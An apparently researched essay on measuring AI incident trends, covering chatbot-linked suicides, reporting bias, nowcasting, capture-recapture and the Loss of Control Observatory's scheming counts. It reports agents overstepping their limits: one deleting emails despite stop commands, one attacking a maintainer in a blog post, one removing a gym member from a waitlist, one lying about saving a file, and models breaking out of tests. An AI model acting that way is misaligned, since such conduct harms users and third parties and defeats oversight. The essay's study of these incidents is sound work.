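Reports of deaths linked to chatbots usually have neither a denominator nor a comparison group, so a growing list of them isn't enough to establish a new danger, even though it looks like evidence of one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, therapist or best friend.

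According to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a 2026 study of a mental-health chatbot, more than 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. That is about 9 per 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the same rate, about 90,000 of them will die this way each year even if chatbots have no effect. If one in ten of those people had told a chatbot about their distress, about 9,000 deaths a year would have a disturbing transcript. A list of a few hundred cases therefore can't show that chatbots have increased the number of deaths.

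The list can't show that chatbots are harmless either. If they raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, they would cause 900 extra deaths a year, but nobody would notice these in the total because suicide rates often change by more than that for other reasons. A reduction of 900 deaths would be just as hard to notice. Individual transcripts are still useful because they can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, which its developer can fix without knowing the effect on the death rate.

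The best published figures on how often users discuss suicide with ChatGPT come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is 1.2 million people a week, based on about 800 million weekly users. The same person may be counted in many weeks, so multiplying by 52 would overstate the yearly number. To judge whether 0.15% is high, researchers would need to know what share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT have suicidal plans in a given week. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially, and that later figures may not be comparable. A rise to 0.2% might therefore reflect only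 a new definition.

A cohort study could show whether there are excess deaths by following chatbot users and similar non-users and comparing their suicide rates. Because suicide is rare, the study would need roughly 270,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, and nearly five million to detect a 20% increase. A study of hospital visits for self-harm would need fewer people because these visits are more common.

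A case-control study starts from the deaths and needs far fewer people. Suppose 150 of 500 people who died by suicide had used a chatbot for emotional support in their last month, compared with 100 of 500 living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history. The odds of use are 150/350 in the first group and 100/400 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.7, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.3. For a rare outcome like suicide, this is close to the ratio of the two risks. But investigators may search a dead person's phone more thoroughly than a living person's, which would create a false difference between the groups. Using usage logs for both groups would avoid this.

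The biggest difficulty in both designs is that people who are already in distress may turn to chatbots, which could link chatbot use to harm even if chatbots did no damage. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes a paper that links extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, provides some evidence that such a link could arise from existing distress, citing a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

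Self-controlled studies reduce this problem by comparing people with themselves. Suppose 100 people each used a chatbot heavily for two weeks out of ten, and each visited a hospital once for self-harm during those ten weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about 20 of the visits should fall in the heavy weeks. If 40 do, the rate in heavy weeks is (40/2)/(60/8), or about 2.7 times the rate in other weeks. Family history and long-standing illness can't explain the difference, because they don't change from week to week. A sudden crisis still could, because it might lead to both more chatbot use and self-harm. For deaths, researchers can compare a person's last week only with earlier weeks.

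The research published so far mostly addresses other questions. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that existing studies test chatbots almost entirely with single messages written by researchers. Chatbots did much worse when the danger emerged indirectly or gradually, as it often does with teenagers, but chatbots' effect on young people's suicide risk "remains unknown". The team calls for studies that follow young users over time.

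One of the largest surveys cited in the review of adolescent mental health covered 3,466 US adolescents, of whom 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Just over 60% had used conversational chatbots, so if the 14.7% refers to everyone surveyed, the figure among users is almost a quarter, which would be alarming. The survey relied on teenagers' memories and did not measure whether they came to more harm than others.

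The evidence on psychosis is at an earlier stage. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In one report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot a contributing factor but not the main cause. The doctors also want population studies to find out how common such harm is.

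### Searching for rare behaviour

Developers can look for harm directly by searching their own transcripts, as Anthropic did in 2026 for signs of its models breaking out of tests. But when the behaviour is rare, most of what a search finds will be false alarms. Suppose a developer searches ten million transcripts, ten of which contain the behaviour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten correct flags, so at most about one flag in 1,000 will be correct.

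OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of harmless messages and OpenAI did not correct for this, two fifths of the messages in that estimate would be false alarms.

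Raw flag counts are even less useful for tracking change. If the behaviour became twice as common, the number of flags in the example would rise from about 10,010 to 10,020, too small an increase to notice. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, there would be 1,000 more flags even if the behaviour had not become more common.

If a second check had its own 0.1% false-positive rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten, and people could then read whatever remained. Two detectors built on the same model will often make the same mistakes, though, so the gain may be much smaller. The developer also needs to know how many real cases the search misses, and can estimate this by planting known examples among the transcripts.

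### When usage is secret

Outsiders usually know much less about exposure than developers do. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US robotaxi companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes serious enough to report to police for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

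The usual substitute for a direct measure of use is a public proxy that should rise and fall with it, such as weekly users, spending or computing capacity. Each can be wrong in a predictable direction. If prices fall, spending will grow more slowly than use. If people give agents longer tasks, agent-hours will grow faster than the number of users.

Traffic researchers sometimes estimate exposure from the crashes themselves. A driver who is hit from behind is usually not at fault, so the number of such crashes should depend mostly on how much a car is driven. But Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers were, though the 95% interval just includes no difference. If the difference is real, this method would understate Waymo's mileage by 40%. The method is more reliable for comparing one fleet with itself over time, provided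 its driving style stays the same.

The AI Incident Database's count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming recording did not change, the number of incidents per use rose only if the relevant use grew by less than 55%. Trout and colleagues' figure for business spending on frontier AI, a rough proxy for use, shows roughly fourfold growth. If use grew fourfold too, incidents per use fell by about 61%. However, business spending is a poor guide to the use behind many incidents, such as deepfake scams made with free tools, so the comparison gives reason to doubt that the rate rose but does not prove that it fell.

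When the proxies for use disagree, an analyst can calculate the change in the incident rate at both the lowest and highest plausible estimates of use. Suppose incidents triple from 40 to 120, and the best estimate is that use doubled, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.5 times. The best estimate of the new rate is then 1.5 times the old one. Allowing for chance, the 95% interval for the growth in incidents runs from 2.1 to 4.3 times. Dividing the low end by 2.5 and the high end by 1.5 gives a range for the rate from 0.84 to 2.9 times its old level, so it may not have risen at all. With ten times as many incidents in both years, the same calculation gives a range from 1.07 to 2.2, so the rate is higher than before even at the low end.

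It also helps to report how large an error in the exposure estimate would fully explain the rise. In this example, use would have to have tripled instead of doubled, which would make the second-year estimate a third too low. A reader who knows the industry can judge whether an error that large is believable. A smaller error could be enough if recording had also improved.

Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about exposure without revealing the total use of their systems. Outsiders need only the ratio of exposure in one period to exposure in another to test whether the incident rate has changed. A company could, for example, publish an index of agent-hours that starts at 100 and rises to 250, with separate figures for each main type of use.

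## How reporting changes the count

Even an analyst who knows the exposure exactly can mistake better record-keeping for growing danger. If the invoice company's staff always logged the same share of incidents, the log would be incomplete but still show the correct trend. A change in reporting bias, however, can look like a regime shift, and most of the biases in AI incident data can change.

### Newsworthiness and language

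Databases built on news reports contain what journalists think is worth a story. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that this selection favours events that are new, emotive or clearly harmful, and leaves out technical failures. They run the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches the social network X for cases of AI systems disobeying or deceiving their users. The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the cases they found. One it does hold is Incident 1542, in which an AI agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The same behaviour on an unknown programmer's computer would have made a much weaker story.

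The count misses incidents that aren't newsworthy, and the number it misses changes as a kind of harm becomes familiar. The first court filing with invented citations was widely reported, but the thousandth may get no coverage. Reports of a familiar harm can therefore level off while the harm keeps growing, and a new kind of harm can seem to surge because it is still novel.

Language barriers also keep incidents out of the count until someone searches for them. When AI-generated videos appeared around Kosovo's election in 2026, Atherton began to read the local coverage and then worked backwards through older stories that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the 25 records that the database's roundup groups under political influence operations.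 Kosovo's large share probably reflects this search, which most other countries haven't had, rather than an unusual concentration of political deepfakes there.

### Late reports and editorial batches

Reporting lag makes recent months look safer than they were. Of the 148 events in that roundup, at least 78 happened before May 2026, at least 47 happened before 2026 began, and one dates from 2020. According to Atherton, several notable events involving AI agents in late July happened too late to be included in the roundup. A count of July's incidents made at that point would have left them out.

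Counting records by the date editors created them avoids this problem but introduces another, because editors work in batches. Eight of the eleven records numbered 1537 to 1547 concern robotaxis, although the events took place between February 2025 and April 2026. On a chart of new records, they would look like a sudden surge. The number of new records rose from 109 in the previous quarter to 148, and the Kosovo search alone could account for more than a third of that rise.

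### Definitions and automated classification

Changing the definition of an incident can immediately raise or lower the count, as changing a case definition does in medicine. The Loss of Control Observatory scores the evidence for each case from 0 to 9 and counts cases that score at least 5. Of its first 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have cut the total by 74%, to 182.

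Software can apply one definition to thousands of articles a day, but it also repeats its mistakes at that scale. When newspapers reported that the Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, the OECD's monitor filed the news as a new entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so a statistic about incidents became an item in another count. The monitor's software also classified students' use of AI smart glasses to cheat in exams as an incident because it harmed the "fairness and integrity" of the exams, though a human editor might well have disagreed.

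Automated collection usually raises the count, because software can process reports without building up a backlog. In 2025 the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that pace, it would take three and a half months to match the 1,140 incidents then in the AI Incident Database.

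A new version of the classifying model can also change the count, even if the written rules stay the same. Checking for this requires a large set of cases that people have classified by hand. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely. If a model agreed with the experts on nine of them, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate would run from about 55% to almost 100%.

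### Stimulated reporting

When one incident gets a lot of attention, people start to notice, recognise and report similar ones. This effect, called stimulated reporting, raises the count, usually for as long as the publicity lasts.

The attempt to delete Yue's emails, in February 2026, shows how strong the attention can be. Of the 895 posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged credible over five months, 112 were about this attempt, all within 17 days. They merged the 112 into a single incident, so the repeats did not inflate their total. But some users who read about Yue's agent may also have recognised the same behaviour in their own agents and posted about it, when a month earlier they would not have. Merging does not correct for this, because those incidents are real and separate and belong in the count.

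Recording both when each incident happened and when it was reported would help to detect whether publicity is driving the reports. If it is, many reports will describe events from weeks or months earlier that people had not thought worth mentioning. The new reports should also include more minor incidents than usual.

### Company silence

Companies know about many incidents that no journalist or user has noticed, and they have good reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad press. Their silence lowers the count, so a new law requiring them to report incidents would make the count jump even if harm had not increased.

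Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured one part of this silence by checking whether companies tell their investors about incidents that are already public. They could match 307 of the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's reports to the US securities regulator in the 12 months after each incident.

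| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had large costs or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. US companies must tell investors about events that would matter to a reasonable investor, but no US rule required them to report AI incidents specifically, so the low number of disclosures is not evidence that they broke the law.

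Careless searching is also unlikely to explain the low disclosure rate. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share missed at about 7%. Even at that limit, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

The study can't show how many incidents companies keep secret, because every incident in it was already public. Its results also mostly reflect a few large companies, since Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. But it does show that company filings are almost useless as an independent check on the incident databases.

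The European Union's AI Act introduces a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious losses of control. Either measure could produce a steep rise in known incidents. Analysts should treat the date of such a rule as a break in the data and compare only periods on the same side of it.

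### Nowcasting

Statisticians can correct for reporting lag if the lag is fairly regular. The method, called nowcasting, divides each recent month's count by the share of reports that have usually arrived by that stage. Suppose a database normally records 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 70% by the end of the next, 90% a month later and the rest within three months. At the end of June, its records look like this:

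| Month of incident | Recorded so far | Usual share recorded by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 45 | 100% | 45 |
| April | 40 | 90% | 44 |
| May | 32 | 70% | 46 |
| June | 18 | 40% | 45 |

The corrected counts have been flat since March, although the raw counts have fallen 60%. The June estimate is the newest and least certain because it rests on only 18 reports. Allowing for chance, the expected final count for June could plausibly be anywhere between 27 and 71. An analyst who wants to detect a shift quickly has to rely on the most recent months, whose estimates are the least certain.

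Nowcasting fails when the lag changes. If the database hired more editors in June and they recorded 60% of the month's incidents instead of 40%, the correct estimate would be 18/0.6 = 30. The table's figure would then be 50% too high, and faster recording would look like a rise in risk.

This method is hard to apply to the AI Incident Database because its editors add old events in irregular batches, some of them years late, so no month's count is ever final. An analyst could limit the estimate to incidents that editors record within, say, six months of the event, and leave out records that came from a special search such as the one on Kosovo. The roundups list each incident's date and the quarter in which editors added the record, so outsiders could estimate the usual lags.

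### Capture-recapture

Nowcasting estimates how many reports will arrive late, but it can't estimate how many incidents nobody will ever report. To estimate those, statisticians use capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. Ecologists catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Two incident lists can serve as the two catches. Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 appear on both. List A then contains 60/150, or 40%, of the incidents on list B. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should contain about 40% of those too, so the total is

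N = (200 × 150)/60 = 500

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so an estimated total of 500 means that about 210 appear on neither. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 420 to 580, accounting only for chance.

That interval is far too narrow if the lists are not independent. Suppose list B's editors got 30 of the 60 shared incidents by reading list A. Without those 30, list B would have 120 incidents and share 30 with list A, and the estimate would be (200 × 120)/30 = 800. Copying inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

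Lists can be dependent even if their editors have never heard of each other. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, but 500 happened inside companies that told nobody. Of the other 500, list A finds 40% and list B independently finds 30%. The lists will have 200 and 150 entries, with 60 in common, as before, and the estimate will again be 500, because it covers only incidents that had some chance of becoming public. Since most AI incident lists depend on the news or social media, this is probably the most serious problem with using the method on them.

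Dependence can also push the estimate up. If one list covers English-language news and the other covers Albanian-language news, they may share only 20 incidents, and the estimate rises to 1,500. Matching errors also raise the estimate. If an analyst fails to recognise 15 of the 60 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. A third list helps because it lets an analyst check whether incidents on two of the lists are unusually likely to appear on the third, but adding lists cannot reveal incidents that all of them are bound to miss.

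A small overlap between the Observatory and the AI Incident Database would be weak evidence of how many incidents both had missed. The incidents they share are likely to be famous ones, such as the attempt to delete Yue's emails, which makes the lists dependent. They also count different things: the Observatory includes an agent that lied to one user about saving a file, which the database's editors would rarely consider a harm.

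### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funds it. It is the most systematic attempt so far to count a type of AI incident without relying on the news. It counts incidents of scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what an AI system's users or developers want.

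The count has four steps:

1. A search of X collects posts that mention AI, contain a word associated with scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 this produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant but keeps doubtful ones. This left 183,420 posts, which the paper also describes as transcripts.
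3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each post and its screenshots and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. Software groups posts that describe the same event, and the team checks every group of three or more posts. This left 698 incidents.

A score of 3 means that an ordinary error is at least as likely an explanation as scheming. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-like behaviour is the more plausible explanation, even if the evidence is partial or the behaviour minor. A score of 7 requires evidence strong enough to worry a sceptical expert. Only 29 incidents scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a popular programming library, who had rejected its code.

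The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a wider category than scheming. It includes cases where an agent openly ignores an instruction, even though the agent hides nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that they often can't tell whether an agent pursued a different goal or misunderstood its task.

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 with their consensus. But the team picked those posts to include clear examples, so the test doesn't show how often Claude wrongly passes a post in the real collection, where only one post in 200 qualifies. If it wrongly passed 0.1% of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 that qualified would be false positives.

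False alarms at a constant rate could not have caused the reported rise, though. At 0.1%, they would have added about 31 incidents to the first month and 53 to the last, if none were duplicates. Without them, the count would have risen more steeply, from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold.

### Is the rise more than talk?

The main finding compares the first and last 32 days of the study:

| | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Growth |
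|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first model | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues applied a Mann-Whitney test to the rise from 2 to 10 incidents a day. The test compares every day in one period with every day in the other. Of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, the later day had more incidents in about 1,017, counting ties as half. If the two periods had the same distribution, a gap that large would occur about once in 200 billion tries.

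This figure assumes that the days are independent, and they aren't, since one viral story can raise the count for two weeks. But the conclusion holds under a much harsher assumption. Suppose each period contained only five independent observations, and all five later ones were higher than all five earlier ones. If nothing had changed between the periods, the chance of that would still be only 1/252, or 0.4%. More incidents did reach X in the later period, but the test can't show whether more incidents happened.

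The researchers compared the growth in incidents with the 1.7-fold rise in scheming posts. If people had simply talked more about AI misbehaviour, incidents should have grown at about the same pace as the posts. The researchers also fitted a model to all 152 days, in which incidents grew by about 47% a month. Adjusting for the daily numbers of scheming posts and negative posts about AI reduced this to roughly 27%. The trend remained significant when the model allowed for clustering, but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.006).

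The number of posts about scheming is not an adequate control. It measures how much people talk about the subject, and 99.5% of the posts contain no credible incident. Jokes about killer robots and logs of an agent deleting files come from different people with different motives. If programmers started routinely posting their agents' logs, reported incidents would grow much faster than the total number of posts.

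Talk is also a poor measure of exposure. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold rise to explain. Trout and colleagues estimate that businesses' spending on frontier AI roughly quadrupled in 2025, but that is only a 1.6-fold rise over four months, too little to explain the rest. Agent use, however, may have grown much faster than overall AI spending. OpenClaw, the software behind Yue's runaway agent and many other incidents in the study, was released only in November 2025, so it had few or no users in the study's first month. The search terms include its name and the names of other products that became popular during the study.

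The control could also be too strict. If agents had begun to misbehave more often, people would have talked about it more, so adjusting for talk would remove part of a real increase.

A better control would be posts that show an ordinary mistake in the same kind of log. The Observatory's scoring model already marks these. If their number also grew about fivefold, wider use and more posting could explain the whole rise. If it grew only 1.7-fold, a change in the agents' behaviour would be much more likely, unless agents had also become less prone to ordinary mistakes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave the cause open, listing better models, wider use, changed reporting and a greater tendency to scheme as possibilities.

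### The jump of July 2026

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes one in which an OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from a waiting list, without being asked, to get its user into a morning class.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a jump this large. If the daily rate had been the same in both months, July's expected count would be about 236 of the 464 incidents, with a standard deviation of 10.8. The actual count was 6.5 standard deviations higher. In the Observatory's earlier data, clustering made the variance of the daily counts about 1.8 times the Poisson prediction. Allowing for this, July is still 4.9 standard deviations above the expected count. The variance would have to be 11 times the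 Poisson prediction for such a jump to be unremarkable.

Incidents nearly doubled from 5.3 a day in June to 9.9 in July, but June was a low starting point. The previous peak, in March, was 10.5 a day, so most of the increase was a return to the spring level. The Observatory's record is 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the new record exceeds the old one by about 23 incidents, which is well within the range of chance. Anyone who attributes July's rise to more dangerous agents also has to explain why incidents fell between March and June.

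Publicity is one possible explanation for July's count. On 21 July, OpenAI made the first of the summer's prominent disclosures about AI models breaking out of tests, which may have prompted users to post about their own agents. The published total for the 30 days to 7 August is 32 higher than the total for July. Both periods include 9 to 31 July, so the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. At a constant rate, they would have had about ten fewer. Even allowing for clustering, the gap between the observed and expected differences is about 2.6 standard deviations, so the rate probably rose during July.

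Two quite different histories fit these totals exactly:

| Incidents a day | 1–20 July | 21–31 July | 1–7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst of publicity that fades | 5.3 | 18.2 | 10.6 |
| A single lasting rise on 21 July | 7.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

In the first case, the rate stayed at June's level until OpenAI's disclosure, and the disclosure's effect was already fading in August. In the second, the rate was about 50% above June's before the disclosure, so publicity could not explain the whole increase. A steady rise through July would also fit the data.

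Wider use of agents probably contributed less. Use that quadruples in a year grows by about 12% a month, but incidents grew by 94% in July. To explain the whole rise, use would have had to almost double that month, which would take a very popular new product or a large company switching agents on for all its customers.

Some evidence counts against a brief burst of publicity as the explanation. In early September, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reported that the Observatory considered the last two months its highest ever. June was too low to be one of them, so the count apparently stayed high in August. The share of incidents with more serious consequences had also grown, whereas stimulated reporting should mainly add minor ones. Neither point is strong, because the test breaches were still in the news at the end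 of August and the article gives no figures for severity. The article also reports the Observatory's warning that its counts depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to post about its failures.

Monthly totals can't distinguish a burst that fades over six weeks from a lasting rise, because both produce similar figures for July and August. Daily counts could, especially if the Observatory listed the date of each event alongside the date of the post. If the rise began on 21 July and consisted largely of older events, publicity would be the likely cause. If it began earlier and most posts described events from the same day, wider use of agents or worse behaviour would be more likely. Distinguishing those two would require figures on the use of agents.

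## Lessons from disease and drug-safety surveillance

Health agencies were working with late, incomplete and publicity-driven reports long before anyone counted AI incidents. To spot an outbreak, they first fix a definition of what counts as a case. Statisticians then estimate how many cases to expect at that time of year without an outbreak, and software raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. An alarm does not confirm an outbreak, so epidemiologists still have to find out whether the cases are real and what connects them.

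### The Farrington algorithm

England and Wales have run an automated outbreak detection system since the early 1990s. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) tested possible improvements to it in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, using twenty years of weekly counts for more than 2,000 diseases, too many to check by eye. Allévius and Höhle (2017) point out in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* that local doctors almost always notice a large cluster in one place, so software helps most with outbreaks spread thinly over many regions.

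European public-health institutes mostly use the Farrington algorithm, according to *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014). With weekly data, it works as follows:

1. Choose reference weeks from the same season. A common choice is the same week of the year and the three weeks on either side, in each of the past five years, which gives 35 weeks.
2. Fit a baseline in which the expected count μ follows log μ = α + βt and the variance is φμ. If φ is above 1, the counts are overdispersed. The trend β stays in only if it is statistically significant, rests on at least three years of data, and does not push the forecast above the highest past count.
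3. Reduce the weight of past outbreaks. Each reference week has a residual, a standardised measure of how far its count lies above or below the baseline. In the UK Health Security Agency's version, which *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes, a week with a residual r above 2.58 gets a weight of 1/r². The baseline is then fitted again.
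4. Calculate the threshold U = μ + z√(φμ + v), where v is the uncertainty in μ itself and z depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms.
5. Raise an alarm if the current count y reaches the threshold, or equivalently if (y − μ)/(U − μ) is at least 1.

Suppose a disease normally causes about ten cases a week at this time of year, but an outbreak caused 40 cases in each of two reference weeks. The first fit gives an average of 11.7 and a φ of about 5, because the two high weeks make the counts look more variable than they normally are. With z at 2.58, the threshold would be 32. But the outbreak weeks have residuals of about 2.9, so their weight falls to about 0.12. The second fit gives an average of 10.2, a φ of about 1.6 and a threshold of 21. A new outbreak of 25 cases a week would therefore trigger an alarm only with the re-weighting.

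The correction fails for long outbreaks. If five of the 35 weeks had 40 cases each, φ would rise so much that the residuals for those weeks would be only about 1.9, and the weeks would keep their full weight. The threshold would then be 43, so an exact repeat of the outbreak would go unnoticed. A long surge in AI incidents could likewise hide the next one.

The main drawback is false alarms. The UK agency accepts a 0.5% chance of one per disease per week, which for 2,000 diseases means about ten a week when nothing is wrong. *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019) reports that epidemiologists at Germany's Robert Koch Institute still spend time and money checking many false alarms. The algorithm also works poorly on small counts. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* describes a hospital trial in which the algorithm caught six of seven outbreaks but raised too many false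 alarms to be useful alone.

For data with little history, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a simpler method called EARS. It raises an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. Allévius and Höhle calculate that with seven days of history, the false-alarm rate is about 1.6% even for normally distributed data, rather than the 0.13% expected from a three-standard-deviation threshold. In an example with about two cases per period, the rate was 9.5%. Many categories of AI incident have counts that low.

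None of these methods can explain why a count is high. Laboratories often report positive tests without saying how many tests they ran, so more testing can look like more disease. In four well-known cases, investigators had to use other evidence to determine the cause.

### Five pneumonia cases in Los Angeles

Between October 1980 and May 1981, doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals treated five young men for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, and two of them died. CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981) was the first published report of what became known as AIDS. Five cases would not have visibly changed the total for all pneumonia, but this type occurred almost only in people with severely weakened immune systems. Four of the men had previously been healthy, and the fifth had recovered from a cancer three years earlier.

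If Los Angeles normally saw one such unexplained case every two years, the chance of five or more in eight months would be about 1 in 40,000. This is the probability if the cases were independent and the diagnoses correct. The doctors had evidence for both, since the men did not know each other and had no known contacts in common, and biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis.

CDC could tell that something had changed before anyone knew the cause. It suggested an immune defect linked to some common exposure, and discussed a virus that all five men carried, which turned out not to be the cause. By the end of 1981, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health, doctors had reported 270 cases of rare diseases among gay men, 121 of whom had died. Newspaper coverage prompted some of those reports. This stimulated reporting helped reveal a real epidemic, but it also means that the rise from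 five to 270 overstates how fast the disease was spreading.

A few strange cases can also mislead. In 1976, a swine flu outbreak at a US army base led to mass vaccination, but the expected epidemic did not occur.

### The AIDS definition of 1993

In January 1993, CDC widened its definition of AIDS for adults and adolescents. The new definition added three illnesses and, more importantly, included anyone with HIV who had a very low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Reported cases more than doubled that year. The first, second and fourth rows below come from CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*, and the third from CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*.

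| | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported cases, age 13 and over | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| Reported cases that met the old definition | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
| Estimated new cases under the old definition, by date of diagnosis | 60,000 | 62,000 | +3% |
| Reported cases in children under 13, whose definition did not change | 783 | 968 | +24% |

The fall of 2% is unreliable, because a doctor who had already reported a patient for a low cell count might not report a later illness from the old list. CDC therefore estimated when each of these patients would develop such an illness, typically after 19 months, and corrected for late reports. That produced the 3% rise, which is probably the best estimate for adults. The children are a less suitable comparison because nearly all had caught HIV from their mothers, and AIDS was growing faster among women than among men.

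The timing also suggested that the new definition caused the increase. Reports were 178% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 1993, but only 67% higher by the fourth. Much of the early surge was a backlog, since 56% of the year's cases had been diagnosed in earlier years. But in the first nine months of 1994, reports were still 74% higher than in the same months of 1992.

An analyst who waited for the surge to pass would therefore have found a lasting rise and might have taken it for a regime shift. When an AI incident database changes its definition or classifying software, it can avoid this problem by applying both the old and new versions to the same incidents for a year. The ratio between the two counts then links the old series to the new one.

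### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound examinations became common and found many small thyroid tumours. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, give the figures for adults:

| | 2006 | 2012 | 2015 |
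|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses | 15,943 | 44,174 | 25,165 |
| New diagnoses per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | 46.6 | 115.0 | 63.5 |
| Deaths from thyroid cancer | 322 | 358 | 331 |

Flat deaths alone don't prove the extra cancers were harmless, because better treatment could have offset a real increase and thyroid cancer can take many years to kill. But the pattern by income also suggests that screening caused the rise in diagnoses. In the two years to mid-2014, 26% of the richest fifth of adults were screened for thyroid cancer, compared with 12% of the poorest fifth. The richest fifth also had more diagnoses but slightly fewer deaths. For lung cancer and stroke, which screening is less likely to over-diagnose, richer people had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths.

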